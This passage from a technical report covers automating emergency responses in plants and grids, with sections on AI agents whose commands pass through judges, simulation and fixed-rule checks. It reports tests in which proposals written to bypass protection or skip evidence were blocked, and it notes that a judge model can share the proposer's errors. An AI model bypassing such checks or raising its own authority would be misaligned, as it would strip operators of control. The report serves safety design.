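A detector that seems very accurate can still produce the low p in the third case. Suppose it examines 10,000 disturbances, of which 100 need the action, and classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It acts in 99 of the 100 real cases and, wrongly, in 99 of the other 9,900, so only half its actions are right. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, therefore give a fuller version of the comparison that includes how often failures occur. It also counts missed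 failures and false alarms for both the person and the machine.

The simple formula assumes that the person never acts wrongly. Without that assumption, delegation can be the better choice in the second case. A person who relies on the same faulty measurement as the machine may make the same mistake. If this happened in 60 per cent of the cases that the machine got wrong, delegation would add a cost of only 40, less than the benefit of 49. A person can also do harm in a real emergency, for instance by disconnecting the wrong line. If this happened in 2 per cent of real emergencies and cost 5,000 each time, delegation would avoid another 0.98 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 98, raising the left side of the formula from 49 to 147.

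NRC's *Item B-17*, a review of safety actions by nuclear operators, assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic safety controls fail once in 10,000. These were rough assumptions for setting priorities, and a designer should not use the figure for automatic controls as the value of 1 − p. A control that responds to its trigger 9,999 times in 10,000 can still take the wrong action far more often than once in 10,000 if the trigger also occurs in situations that need a different action, as with Spain's load shedding.

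A company should also refuse some actions that would reduce the average loss of power. Suppose cutting off a 100 MW district would save another 3,000 MW of customers, and no person could act in time. Automating the cut would reduce the average loss even if only one cut in twenty were right, because each cut would save an average of 150 MW and needlessly disconnect an average of 95 MW. But the district would lose power needlessly 19 times for each time the cut saved the grid, and its residents would have good reason to object. A company may also want to rule out any action that could black out a whole region if it went wrong, even if that action reduced the average loss.

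### Five responses compared

The table applies the six questions to typical cases. A particular plant or grid may need different answers.

| Response | Time for a person | Trigger and testing | If the action is wrong | Interactions | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a standby pump | Seconds to minutes | Clear, easy to test | Usually little harm; stop the pump | Other pumps and tank controls | Act and report |
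| Switching a reactor | Under a minute if voltage rises fast | Direct voltage measurement; simulations can test it | Voltage moves the wrong way; switch back | Other voltage controls | Act and report, with a delay and a limit on repeats |
| Rerouting power | Usually minutes | Depends on a model of the whole grid | Another line may overload and trip | Line protection and remedial action schemes | Act after approval, except in cases studied beforehand |
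| Cutting off a district | Seconds in a frequency collapse, minutes in a slow overload | Clear for frequency, less so for a predicted overload | Customers lose power needlessly | Generator protection and voltage controls | Automatic in a collapse, approval in a slow overload |
| Restarting after a blackout | Hours | No single trigger; starting conditions vary | A second collapse or damaged equipment | Nearly all protection and control | People decide; machines check and carry out individual steps |

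Even starting the standby pump automatically needs a condition. Running it would worsen the loss of water from a burst pipe, so the scheme should leave the pump off and raise an alarm if the tank level is falling.

Cutting off a district appears under two arrangements because it can have two triggers. If the frequency is collapsing, waiting for approval would probably black out the whole area. An overloaded line that can carry its load for 15 minutes may give an operator time to find a remedy that leaves everyone connected.

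The case for full automation is weakest during a restart, because people have time to think and each blackout leaves different equipment working. Delay still harms customers, who remain without power. Software that gathers information and checks the next step could shorten the outage while people still make the decisions.

### How far organisations would go

Nuclear regulators prefer automation for fast faults that engineers have analysed in advance. ONR does not apply its 30-minute rule to severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed for, but it advises considerable caution about relying on early action by operators, who know such accidents only from exercises and limited simulators. NRC has been less prescriptive. It considered new criteria that would have made plants automate more operator actions, at an estimated cost of $72 million, but closed the matter in 2000 without new requirements.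 It concluded that better training, plant-specific simulators, improved emergency procedures and safety studies of each plant had dealt with the concern.

Grid organisations are more cautious about AI. Marot and colleagues at the French grid company RTE oppose a fully autonomous grid. They accept that machines could take over some tasks but want operators to do more than supervise automation. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports a similar position from EPRI, whose plan for future control rooms keeps a person involved and preserves manual control of generation, switching and restoration.

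The California grid operator CAISO already uses AI agents to review requests to take equipment out of service. Khuhro, whose company built the system with CAISO, reports that each night it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. Because human reviewers have the final say and can check the evidence before the equipment goes out of service, success at this task is weak evidence for letting AI act during a cascade.

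*Enline* (2026), a case description from Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, covers an assistant closer to live operation. The assistant recommends actions to grid operators, who keep final authority and accept 70 to 85 per cent of its recommendations. That rate does not show whether they rejected the right ones, because an operator who approved recommendations at random could have the same rate.

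The nuclear and grid positions conflict less than they appear to. ONR's preference applies to fixed functions that engineers can analyse before an accident, while Marot and colleagues discuss AI that might have to choose among many possible actions during one. An AI that acts on its own could meet much the same standard as conventional automation if it chose only from actions that engineers had tested, within fixed limits. Its choices would still need testing, and each command would need to be checked before it reached the equipment.

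The loss of skill that worries Marot and colleagues could also affect the cost comparison. In the second case above, a person acts in time on 95 per cent of occasions, and the decision should stay with people. If operators came to rely on recommendations and that figure fell to 80 per cent, the left side would rise from 49 to 196, above the 100 on the right. Delegation would look justified, but only because the assistant had made the operators worse at the task. A company should therefore time its crews without the assistant before introducing it and at regular intervals afterwards.

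## Checking an AI system's proposed action before it reaches the equipment

An AI system can choose a well-tested action at the wrong moment, such as starting a standby pump while a burst pipe is emptying the tank. A check between the AI and the equipment can stop such a command, but only if it detects the problem the AI missed and finishes in time. Researchers have tried several kinds of check, almost entirely in simulations.

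### Proposing, checking and executing

In the usual design, the AI proposes an action, a separate program checks it, and a third program sends approved commands to the equipment. The AI has no connection that would let it skip the check. If a bad command gets through, a separate protection system with its own limits disconnects equipment or stops the plant.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built this design around a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight automatic control loops, 22 alarms, five pumps with standbys, and 11 interlocks, protective functions that override other commands when a measurement crosses a limit. A language model can change a control loop's target within a set range, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing.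 It cannot alter or bypass an interlock.

The interlocks use the simulated plant's true condition, while the AI and the control loops receive measurements that may be wrong. A real plant can approximate this by giving the protection system its own sensors. Even a correct interlock command can fail if the equipment is faulty. In one scenario, an interlock can command a gas vent to open fully when a fault lets the vent open only a fifth of the way.

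Protection is a better backstop in a chemical plant than on a grid. An interlock that stops a plant interrupts production but usually leaves the plant in a safer state. When protection trips an overloaded line, the power moves to other lines, so one bad command could start a cascade even if every relay works correctly.

### What each check can catch

Every proposal in the simulated plant goes through a format check, which rejects unknown commands and values outside the permitted range. The check stops a command to start a pump that does not exist, but not a command to start the wrong pump. Vyas and Mercangöz compared using only this check with four stricter arrangements.

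| Arrangement | What it accepts | If it accepts nothing after four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Format check only | Any valid command | No valid command goes out |
| Model as judge | Actions that a second call to the same language model approves | No new command |
| Simulation | Actions that restore the plant in a 30-minute forecast | Uses the best attempt if it beats doing nothing |
| Fixed rules | Actions with the required evidence, authority and procedure | No new command |
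| Fixed rules and simulation | Actions that pass the rules and keep enough margin in the forecast | No new command |

The judge checks whether the action fits the suspected fault, moves the plant in the right direction and is proportionate to the problem. But it may share the first model's misunderstanding. Suppose ten of every hundred proposals are bad. A judge that catches 80 per cent of them lets two through. If most of the bad proposals come from a misunderstanding the judge shares, it might catch only 20 per cent and let eight through.

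A simulation check copies the plant's current state and calculates what would happen over the next half hour with and without the proposed action. It compares the two because doing nothing is unsafe when the plant is already heading for a trip. A check that rejects every imperfect action can therefore do harm.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fixed rules. Both people who wrote *OperAItor* helped to write them, along with staff of the company Refiant, so the plant experiment is not an independent test of the rules. For example, if the AI asks to open the blowdown valve, which releases gas from the reactor, it must submit a record that cites pressure readings from a trusted log, names the hazard and includes a plan for recovering afterwards. The AI's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. The program then checks that the AI has authority for this action, that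 the plant's operating mode allows it, and that the record covers the required steps of the procedure.

A proposal that fails any rule fails altogether, however well it does on the others. Misra and colleagues distinguish three levels of authority: advising, proposing actions for a person to approve, and acting within fixed limits. Poor evidence can lower the AI's authority during an event, but the AI cannot raise its own authority by arguing that the situation demands more. Holding, verifying a measurement and escalating are valid proposals. Misra and colleagues warn that passing the rules does not give permission to deploy a system.

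In a separate test of the rules, a program submitted proposals that the researchers had written to be inadmissible. The rules blocked its proposals in 12 of 20 cases: four attempts to bypass protection, six requests for blowdown or emergency cooling without the required evidence, and two changes that skipped steps in a procedure.

An action can satisfy all these rules and still make matters worse, because the rules do not predict its effect. The fifth arrangement therefore adds a forecast of the safety margin. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 3 bar and an interlock acts at 4 bar. The margin is 1 at normal pressure and 0 at the limit. If the pressure would peak at 3.5 bar with no action, the smallest margin is 0.5. If it would peak at 3.75 bar with the proposed action, the smallest margin is 0.25. The check rejects any action that reduces the smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with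 doing nothing, so it rejects this one, although the pressure would stay below the limit.

### Twenty faults and five arrangements

Vyas and Mercangöz tested the arrangements on 20 scenarios: ten single faults, seven pairs and three combinations of three. Without an AI agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The researchers then ran each scenario once with every combination of arrangement and language model. All four models were small, and three ran on the researchers' own computers.

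| Model | Format check only | Model as judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

*Plant stops in 20 scenarios*

For the three stronger models, nearly all the benefit came from having an agent at all. Each had seven stops with only the format check and five to eight with a stricter check. Each scenario was run only once, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance. The fixed rules gave the best result for GPT-5 nano and the worst for Qwen3, so the experiment does not support choosing one check for every model.

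Llama 3.2, the weakest model, improved much more with the fixed rules. Its stops fell from 13 to seven, but rose to 15 with a judge. In the four scenarios where the only fault was a failed pump, Llama issued no command with only the format check, but with the fixed rules it started a standby pump within two and a half minutes of the fault. Those scenarios probably account for most of the improvement.

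Rejecting bad proposals cannot explain why a model starts to act. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record and the feedback on rejected attempts may have guided Llama towards a usable command. The arrangements with fixed rules also used a language model to plan the response. The result is therefore evidence for the whole arrangement, and a designer who copied only the rules might not get the same benefit.

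In another 100 runs, GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes throughout the fault. There were nine stops with only the format check, 11 with a judge, five with simulation, five with fixed rules and six with both simulation and fixed rules. Checks may matter more when an agent has more chances to do harm, but these runs also used a different diagnosis method and gave different feedback after a rejection, which could also explain the difference.

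### Routine faults and hard ones

When a single pump failed, an agent usually kept the plant running. It had to identify the pump and start the standby, and the plant's knowledge base linked the fault to that command. Conventional automation already handles this kind of routine response.

The harder cases involved equipment that affects several parts of the plant. In one scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column leaked. With only the format check in place, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, so the controller drew out more liquid while the leak was already emptying the drum. In the simulation, the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes without an agent.

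With the simulation check, the agent reduced the feed and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. The column then needed less liquid from the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended. The forecast helped because it covered the action's effect on connected equipment as well as on the measurement that triggered the alarm.

A slower fault in the reactor's gas vent led to a different mistake. Two agents, one with only the format check and one with a judge, made repeated changes to feed and pressure. Both kept the plant running through the fault, but their changes drained the drum, which stopped the plant at about minutes 237 and 246, after the fault had ended. A test that ended when the first alarm cleared would have counted both as successes.

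More information did not reliably prevent such errors. Vyas and Mercangöz reran six failed scenarios with extra explanations of the plant and also tried a larger model, GPT-5 mini. In several trials, both models still proposed sending more liquid from the drum to the column while the drum was draining, even though the input included the relevant levels and control loops.

In four scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling, and three of these also included other faults. A search of a list of permitted actions found no single action that could keep the plant within its limits. The search did not test combinations of actions, which might have worked. If no permitted action is adequate, a check can at best block the harmful ones and escalate early enough for people to shut the plant down in an orderly way. An agent gets no credit for this when it is scored by the number of plant stops.

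These four scenarios and three with the leaking drum account for most of the stops that remained with the stronger models. A better check might help with the leaks. The cooling failures probably need better planning of combined actions, more spare cooling or a different plant design.

### Deciding before the plant stops

The researchers paused the simulated plant while the agent and the check worked, so no simulated time passed even when a decision took several minutes. A real plant would have kept moving towards its limits during those minutes.

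The slowest arrangement, Mistral 7B with simulation, took an average of 405 seconds per decision. In the simulation, the reflux pump, which returns liquid from the drum to the column, fails at minute 10, and the plant stops 414 seconds later, at minute 16.9. In a separate test, the monitoring program took up to two minutes to confirm this fault. If the agent waits the full two minutes for confirmation, it has 294 seconds left, and the average decision arrives 111 seconds too late.

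The next table applies the same calculation to two slower faults, assuming that confirmation takes two minutes each time.

| Arrangement | Average decision | Spare time, reflux pump | Spare time, product pump | Spare time, leaking drum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, fixed rules | 28 s | 4.4 min | 9.9 min | 33.7 min |
| GPT-5 nano, simulation | 118 s | 2.9 min | 8.4 min | 32.2 min |
| Qwen3 8B, fixed rules | 219 s | 1.3 min | 6.8 min | 30.6 min |
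| Mistral 7B, simulation | 405 s | −1.9 min | 3.7 min | 27.5 min |

An alarm from the failed pump could start the decision without waiting for confirmation. Even if it did so the moment the pump stopped, the slowest arrangement would leave only about nine seconds for the standby pump to restore the flow. The decision times are also averages, so some decisions would take longer.

Faster computers would shorten the delay, and GPT-5 nano was much quicker than the models that ran locally. But a language model is a poor choice for starting a reflux pump when a simple automatic scheme can do it in seconds. The slower arrangements are better suited to the leaking drum, because the right action is less obvious and there is over half an hour to find it.

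A slow check also relies on old information. A check that takes 405 seconds approves an action based on measurements that are nearly seven minutes old. The program that sends the command should therefore compare the latest measurements with those the check used, and cancel the command if they differ too much.

### When the simulator is wrong

The simulation check in the chemical plant was as accurate as such a check can be, because it used an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its faults. A simulator for a real plant has to estimate the plant's condition from measurements and has errors of its own.

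Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested such a check on a simulated grid with 14 junctions. A program that proposed random actions stood in for the AI and made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. The check simulated each proposal and blocked all 421. But Rafy used the same model as the check to decide which proposals were unsafe, so this result shows only that the check applied its own rules correctly. When the lines' true ratings were 20 per cent lower than those in the model, the check accepted about 30 per cent of unsafe actions. With errors of up to 20 per cent in the measured loads, it accepted about 6 per cent.

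In the three-line example, the model might give each line a limit of 140 MW when the true limit is 112 MW. An action that leaves 130 MW on each line would pass the check and overload all three. The AI would probably make the same mistake if it used the same figures.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) examined that shared mistake on a simulated local grid with many solar installations. The AI had to decide whether some installations could export more power without raising the voltage too far. A local line has three conductors, called phases, and the grid company's records show which one each small installation uses. If a record is wrong, the simulator adds the power to the wrong phase and can miss excessive voltage on the phase the installation actually uses. When the records contained such errors, a simulation check that also screened for bad data approved 42 per cent of unsafe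 requests.

Xia added two sources of evidence that neither the AI nor the simulator had used. The first was voltage readings from customers' electricity meters. The second was a probe, in which the system makes a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the rise in voltage with the forecast.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved when phase records were wrong | Safe requests rejected when the data were correct |
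|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 42% | 3% |
| Simulation with a 0.5% voltage margin | 13% | 51% |
| Simulation, meter readings and probe | 12% | 22% |

A wider margin caught about as many errors as the extra evidence but rejected more than twice as many safe requests. The rejection rates are high partly because Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit. The extra evidence was not fully independent because the meters relied on the same phase records, which probably explains some of the remaining unsafe approvals.

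A probe is suitable for increasing solar output because the operator can make part of the change and then reverse it. Actions like opening a circuit breaker can't be done partially, so checking them requires other evidence, such as a measurement at the far end of the line or a call to substation staff.

### Whether an AI will check for itself

Xia also tested three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, with access to the same meters and probe. No rule required them to use either, but they read the meters in 89 to 100 per cent of cases. When phase records were wrong, Haiku caused a voltage violation in four of 23 unsafe cases, Sonnet in one and Opus in none. A simple script that relied on the simulation caused violations in 13.

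With the checking procedure in their instructions, the models committed one, four and two violations, a change that could be due to chance. An enforced check outside the models left one violation across the 69 cases. The models were also cautious when the data were correct, releasing only 68 to 76 per cent of the solar power that was safe to release, compared with 96 per cent for the script with the enforced check.

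In a later experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the full check as a tool. They called it in at least 93 per cent of cases when it was optional, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Nearly all the violations came from actions the check had approved, so the check needed improving.

The compulsory check blocked all 72 violations by a script that never called it. It also blocked all of the script's safe actions, because none had approval. A company should keep the check compulsory because a model that checks voluntarily today might behave differently after an update or in an unfamiliar situation.

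### Acting AI on power grids

Researchers often test grid controllers in competitions where a program has to keep a simulated grid running through changing demand and sudden line outages. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for a grid with 118 junctions and 186 lines. The program kept the grid running throughout 189 of 208 week-long final tests. It made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest in 10.2 seconds, in a simulation that moves in five-minute steps.

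The controller generates possible actions, simulates the main candidates ten minutes ahead and compares the results. This check lets it make good use of an existing optimisation program that performs poorly alone. In the researchers' own tests, the program by itself completed 70 of 764 weeks, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing. Most of its failures came from changes in generation that the power stations could not deliver. Inside the controller, the program's proposals had to pass a simulation, and the controller completed 706 weeks with the program and 631 without it.

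The controller also scores higher because the competition's simulator cancels some outages in a region if one of certain lines there is already disconnected. The controller keeps such lines out of service to prevent those outages. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues turned this rule off, the number of these outages rose from 62 to 2,378 and completed weeks fell from 706 to 679. On a real grid, having one line already out would not stop a storm from damaging others in the region, and having fewer lines in service would weaken the grid.

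Adding a learned program to propose actions gave this controller no detectable gain, and a program that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports more success with machine learning on a grid with 14 junctions. Its controller, which also searches ahead by simulation, kept the grid running for an average of 98.43 per cent of the test period, compared with 10.5 per cent for doing nothing. A version that searched without learned guidance still reached about 90 per cent. Both results suggest that much of the performance comes from trying actions in an accurate simulator, which a real control room does not have.

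These competitions also allow more time than the last stage of a cascade does. In the larger one, a line can stay moderately overloaded for three five-minute steps before it trips, but it trips at once if it carries more than twice its limit. A controller that takes a second to act could help with a moderate overload, but with a severe one it would have to deal with the consequences of losing the line.

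Language models have operated simulated grids too. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one model writes a list of commands and a separate program carries them out. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that changes a generator's settings, recalculates the power flows and tries again until no limits are broken or it has made 50 attempts. On a live grid, each attempt would affect customers, so the agent should work on a simulated copy of the grid and submit only its final plan for checking.

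Testing with real equipment connected to a simulated grid is closer to actual operation than pure simulation. It can reveal delays and faults in the equipment that simulation would miss, without putting customers at risk. Sandia, a US national laboratory, tested AI voltage controls this way, using commercial inverters and battery hardware.

Many control-room projects, including the alarm assistants that only answer questions, do not let AI act. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a system that takes its figures from established analysis programs and leaves decisions to operators. The pilot in CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* also leaves the final decision to operators.

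Switzerland's grid company, Swissgrid (2026), reports that it has gone further and uses an AI tool to decide how much control energy the grid needs, select the cheapest offers and activate them automatically, while operators keep an overview. Control energy makes up the difference when generation or consumption departs from its schedule (Steiner, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*). The tool acts on a live national grid, but its task is frequent and narrowly defined. Choosing between offers of control energy is much easier to specify and test in advance than rerouting power after several lines have failed.

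## Recognising a novel event and handing it to people

Engineers can test an automatic response only in the conditions they think of. When a plant or grid moves outside those conditions, the test results are no longer good evidence that the response will work. The system should then hand the decision to a person or fall back on a simpler response, so it has to detect unfamiliar conditions early enough to do either.

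### Signs that conditions are unfamiliar

A program can look for novel events by comparing measurements with expectations, since it can't search for them by name. Four kinds of mismatch are useful, and the examples here use the three identical lines that supply a city.

| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| A measurement far from normal | A line that usually carries 60 to 100 MW carries 135 MW |
| A broken relation between measurements | Two lines that should share the load equally carry 120 MW and 80 MW |
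| Disagreement between models | One program predicts 90 MW on a line after the next failure, and another predicts 150 MW |
| A failed prediction | A power station in the city raises its output by 20 MW, but the flow into the city does not fall |

Process engineers have a standard statistic for each of the first two. They apply principal component analysis to a record of normal running to find the main patterns in which measurements rise and fall together. Two or three patterns often explain most of the predictable variation (Kourti and MacGregor, 1995, *Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods*). Hotelling's T-squared (T²) measures how far the plant has moved along its usual patterns. Squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far the readings have departed from those patterns.

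T² = sum over the patterns of (movement along the pattern)² / (its normal variance)

SPE = sum over the sensors of (measured value − value the patterns predict)²

Suppose a pipe has a flow meter at each end. Both meters average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Let a and b be the two meters' distances from 100, in units of 10. The one main pattern is that both move together, and the formulas become:

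T² = (a + b)² / 3.6

SPE = (a − b)² / 2

If the readings follow a bell curve, T² exceeds 6.6 only 1 per cent of the time during normal running, and SPE exceeds 1.3 just as rarely.

| Situation | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | T² (limit 6.6) | SPE (limit 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy day | 120 | 120 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Surge | 140 | 140 | **17.8** | 0 |
| Leak | 115 | 85 | 0 | **4.5** |

During the leak, each meter is closer to its average than on the busy day, so separate limits on the two meters would miss the leak. Kourti and MacGregor found the same effect in a simulated plastics reactor that was gradually fouling. A combined chart of five product properties detected every fouled reading, but separate charts would have missed two. They recommend SPE for detecting completely new types of event, because these tend to break the old patterns. T² is still needed for events that follow a usual pattern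 too far, such as the surge.

Disagreement between models is more useful for an AI controller. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge from uncertainty caused by randomness in the grid itself. The first kind can be high when conditions are far from the AI's training data, and only this kind is a good reason to call a person, because people can't predict random events such as gusts of wind any better than the AI can. One way to estimate it is to train several copies of a model and compare their predictions. If five copies predict between 118 and 122 MW on a line, their training probably covered the situation, but if their predictions range from 90 to 160 MW, it probably didn't. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since a wrong line rating in the shared training data would skew all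 five predictions.

*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026), a study of bearing faults, uses two tests to decide when a program that identifies faults should answer "unknown". Both use the distance between a new reading and the typical reading for each known fault. The program answers "unknown" if the distance to the nearest fault is more than 0.3 times the distance to the second nearest, or more than three standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1, a reading at distances 2 and 10 from the two nearest faults passes both tests. A reading at 2 and 4 fails the first because it could be either fault. A reading at 20 and 100 passes the first but fails the second because it resembles neither.

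Failed predictions can reveal a change that no sensor reports. *A Learning-Driven Stochastic Hybrid System Framework for Detecting Unobservable Contingencies* (2025) uses the errors in a grid model's predictions to work out which outage has probably occurred. But a prediction can fail only after some time has passed. If a machine has already acted on the prediction, its action may have made the novel event worse before the failure reveals it.

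### Dangers that look normal

None of these signs measures danger. If the city regularly draws 300 MW through its three lines, both statistics will be low even though losing one line would black out the city. Novelty detection therefore cannot replace contingency analysis.

Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose a cooler is slowly clogging and a controller opens the cooling valve from 40 to 95 per cent to compensate. The temperature stays normal until the valve can open no further, then rises quickly. Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control can "camouflage" failures in this way. A monitor should therefore track valve positions and other control actions as well as the temperatures and pressures they control.

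A neural network trained only on data from normal operation can fail to detect some faults. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 20 faults in a standard simulated chemical plant. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, the network averaged 0.77, but it scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on four faults. Researchers widely regard three of the four as undetectable. The fourth was a sudden change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water.

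Detection also depends on the method. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) tested monitors on a version of this plant with much smaller faults than usual. A monitor based on principal components detected none of them, while methods that allowed for curved relations between measurements did better.

Detecting faults is even harder in real plants than in simulated ones. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detection methods using F1, a score that combines the share of signals that were correct with the share of faults found. The average was 0.859 on the simulated plant but 0.532 on data from a small real distillation plant, where no method scored above 0.718. The real faults developed gradually, control loops masked them, and the sensors had 5 to 20 times as much noise as in the simulation. The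 simulator is also an easy test, since even an untrained neural network has scored above 0.93 on it.

### False handovers and missed ones

A strict threshold produces fewer false handovers but misses more real events. The next table uses the pipe example again, with one check a minute and a small leak that makes the two meters differ by 16 on average.

| SPE limit exceeded in normal running | False signals a day | Chance that one check catches the leak |
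|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 72 | 72% |
| 1% of the time | 14 | 48% |
| 0.1% of the time | 1.4 | 22% |

With the middle limit and one real novel event a month, an operator would receive about 430 false signals for every real one, and would probably stop taking them seriously long before the real one came. Waiting for several abnormal checks in a row removes many false signals but delays the real ones. Hartung and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable in distillation, where faults develop over 10 to 60 minutes.

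Simulation can help a company choose a detector, but the company has to settle the trade-off by setting the threshold on data from its own plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, added simulated cyberattacks to data from a simulated chemical plant and from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. With false signals held to 0.1 per cent, detectors that did well on one tended to do well on the other, but the share of attacks they caught on the simulator did not carry over to the real facility.

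The threshold for flagging an event as novel can be looser if the first flag requires little action from operators. A weak sign of novelty can appear in the status window as an event and also stop the AI from trying anything ambitious. The AI can wait to hand the event to people until the sign persists or a second kind of mismatch appears.

### What a handover must contain

An operator who receives only the message "conditions unfamiliar, take over" has to start investigating from scratch. If a burst pipe has stopped the refinery's cooling pump, as in the earlier example, a useful handover would contain the following.

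| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| State | Cooling pump A has stopped, column pressure is high and the relief valve is open |
| Actions taken | The machine cut the heat to the column by 30 per cent at 14:02; it has not started the standby pump |
| What does not fit | The tank level is falling, but after a pump failure it should hold steady or rise |
| Time left | The tank will be empty at about 14:20 |
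| Who is in control | The machine, until the operator accepts; if nobody accepts by 14:12, it shuts the unit down |

The message should describe how the event doesn't fit known patterns before it offers any diagnosis. If it opens with "pump A has probably failed", the operator may look only for evidence of a pump failure. Marot and colleagues list two relevant biases in grid operators' decisions: relying too much on the first piece of information, and paying more attention to whatever confirms an existing belief.

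The system may also detect an event correctly but give the wrong explanation for it. Ammar Khodja and colleagues checked the links their network had learned between sensors against known physical connections in the plant. At most two of the 30 strongest links matched, compared with six for a simple correlation. A handover that presented such links as causes could send the operator to the wrong equipment.

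Timing the handover is difficult because an operator needs time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over suddenly has to act with much less information. Suppose harm is 20 minutes away, and the operator needs 12 minutes to understand the problem and three to act. The machine can then try its own remedies for at most five minutes before handing over.

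The state must also include how hard the automatic controls are working. With the clogged cooler, an operator who sees a normal temperature and switches to manual control may not realise that the valve is almost fully open.

### Less practice and harder cases

Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest, including the rarest and hardest cases, to an operator who now has less practice at everything. When a person has to take over, something is usually wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than average.

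Bainbridge supports this with evidence about operators' skills. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced operators make it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often.

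Watching the machine is a poor substitute for practice. In laboratory studies of vigilance, even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

Computer help can also fail because operators don't rely on it. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with the computer's help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The airline pilots who approved automated descents without noticing conflicts, by contrast, relied on automation too much. A designer who fixes one of these problems by changing how much operators trust the computer may cause the other.

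The argument implies that operators handle emergencies less well when automation leaves them out of practice, but whether automation makes a plant more dangerous depends on how much worse they get. Suppose operators face 20 emergencies a year and mishandle 2 per cent of them, or 0.4 a year. Automation then prevents all but one emergency a year, but the operators, now out of practice, have a 20 per cent chance of mishandling it. That is an average of 0.2 a year, half as many as before. If the chance were 50 per cent, they would mishandle 0.5 a year, and the plant would be worse off than without automation.

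Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who regarded automation as essential but worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some of their hesitation came from working with too many tools and outdated systems. Their questionnaire answers are evidence of these worries but do not show that skills have declined.

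Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults, but trainers can present faults that are new to the trainee. This teaches general strategies for diagnosis, which are more useful in a novel event than a memorised procedure. Bainbridge considers it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. These remedies are plausible, but Bainbridge does not measure how much they help. A company could measure this by testing crews on unfamiliar simulated faults one, six and twelve months after training and comparing the results.

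### The Baltimore load shed

On 11 August 2025, thick fog surrounded the Brandon Shores substation near Baltimore. Contamination, mostly salt, had built up on its insulators, which hold live equipment in place without letting current escape. Combined with moisture, it let electricity jump across them. ReliabilityFirst's *August 2025 Baltimore Load Shed Event* (2025) describes how the local grid company (BGE) and PJM, which coordinates the grid across all or parts of 13 states, dealt with the failure.

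| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:38 | A line from the substation trips and reconnects |
| 04:02 | Operators disconnect the line after staff report a flash in the substation |
| 07:38 | The whole substation is out of service, along with two large generating units |
| 08:45 to 09:00 | PJM calls on customers who have agreed to cut their demand |
| 13:03 | BGE asks the public to save electricity |
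| 15:00 | PJM orders a 5 per cent voltage reduction, which saves about 60 MW |
| 15:52 | PJM orders load shedding, and BGE cuts off about 20 MW |
| 16:05 | BGE returns three lines to service |
| 16:20 | PJM directs BGE to reconnect the customers |

The cut affected about 4,000 customers for 28 minutes. ReliabilityFirst estimates that a cascade could have cut off more than 1,500 MW, while PJM put the figure at about 1,200 MW.

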